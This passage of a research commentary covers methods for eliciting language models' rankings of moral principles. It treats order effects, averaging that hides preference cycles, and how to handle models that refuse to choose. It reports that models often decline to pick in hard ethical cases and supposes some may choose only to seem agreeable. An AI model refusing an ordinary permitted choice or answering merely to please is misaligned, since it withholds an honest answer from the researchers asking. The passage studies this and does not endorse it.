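Order effects can even create a ranking. Suppose each question compares two principles from a fixed list and always shows the one higher on the list first. A model that always answered "1" would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the order would reverse that ranking. Its choices would meet the 90% standard both times without depending on the situations at all.

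### What averaging hides

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all 12 of its choice sets. The averaged answers of four of the five models met both the 50% standard and the mixture standard, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. Gemini's averaged answers fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 sets did.

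Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model always picks x over y, y over z and z over x when the options are in one order, and makes the opposite choices when we reverse the order. Its choices form a cycle in each order, but it picks each option in a pair 50% of the time on average, so it appears indifferent between all three.

This matters for *Utility Engineering*, which averages over both orders before estimating utilities. Averaging treats a model that always answers "A" as indifferent, which is reasonable, but it would also treat two opposite cycles as indifference. The comparison is limited because Wasson and colleagues also averaged over six sets of different situations, and a model could rank the principles differently in different sets without being inconsistent. Checking for cycles within each order before averaging, as Chawla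 and colleagues did, would help.

### When a model won't choose

Chawla and colleagues report that language models often refuse when asked to pick between two alternatives, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may say that they are picking at random. The coin toss in the researchers' mixture model allows for this. But each ranking uses a single coin-toss probability for all pairs, so the mixture model can't show which pairs a language model is unable to compare.

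Wasson and colleagues found that Gemini gave some probability to answers such as "Both" and "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. This is weak evidence that Gemini could compare the situations, because it was instructed to reply only with a number. A fairer test would offer both "I can't compare these" and "they are equally good" as answers.

Even then, a model might refuse to choose because its training discourages taking sides, or choose without having a preference because it has learned to be agreeable. The experiments on people deal with a similar problem by attaching a penalty to declining. It is less clear what would count as a penalty for a language model, so the small-improvement test may work better.
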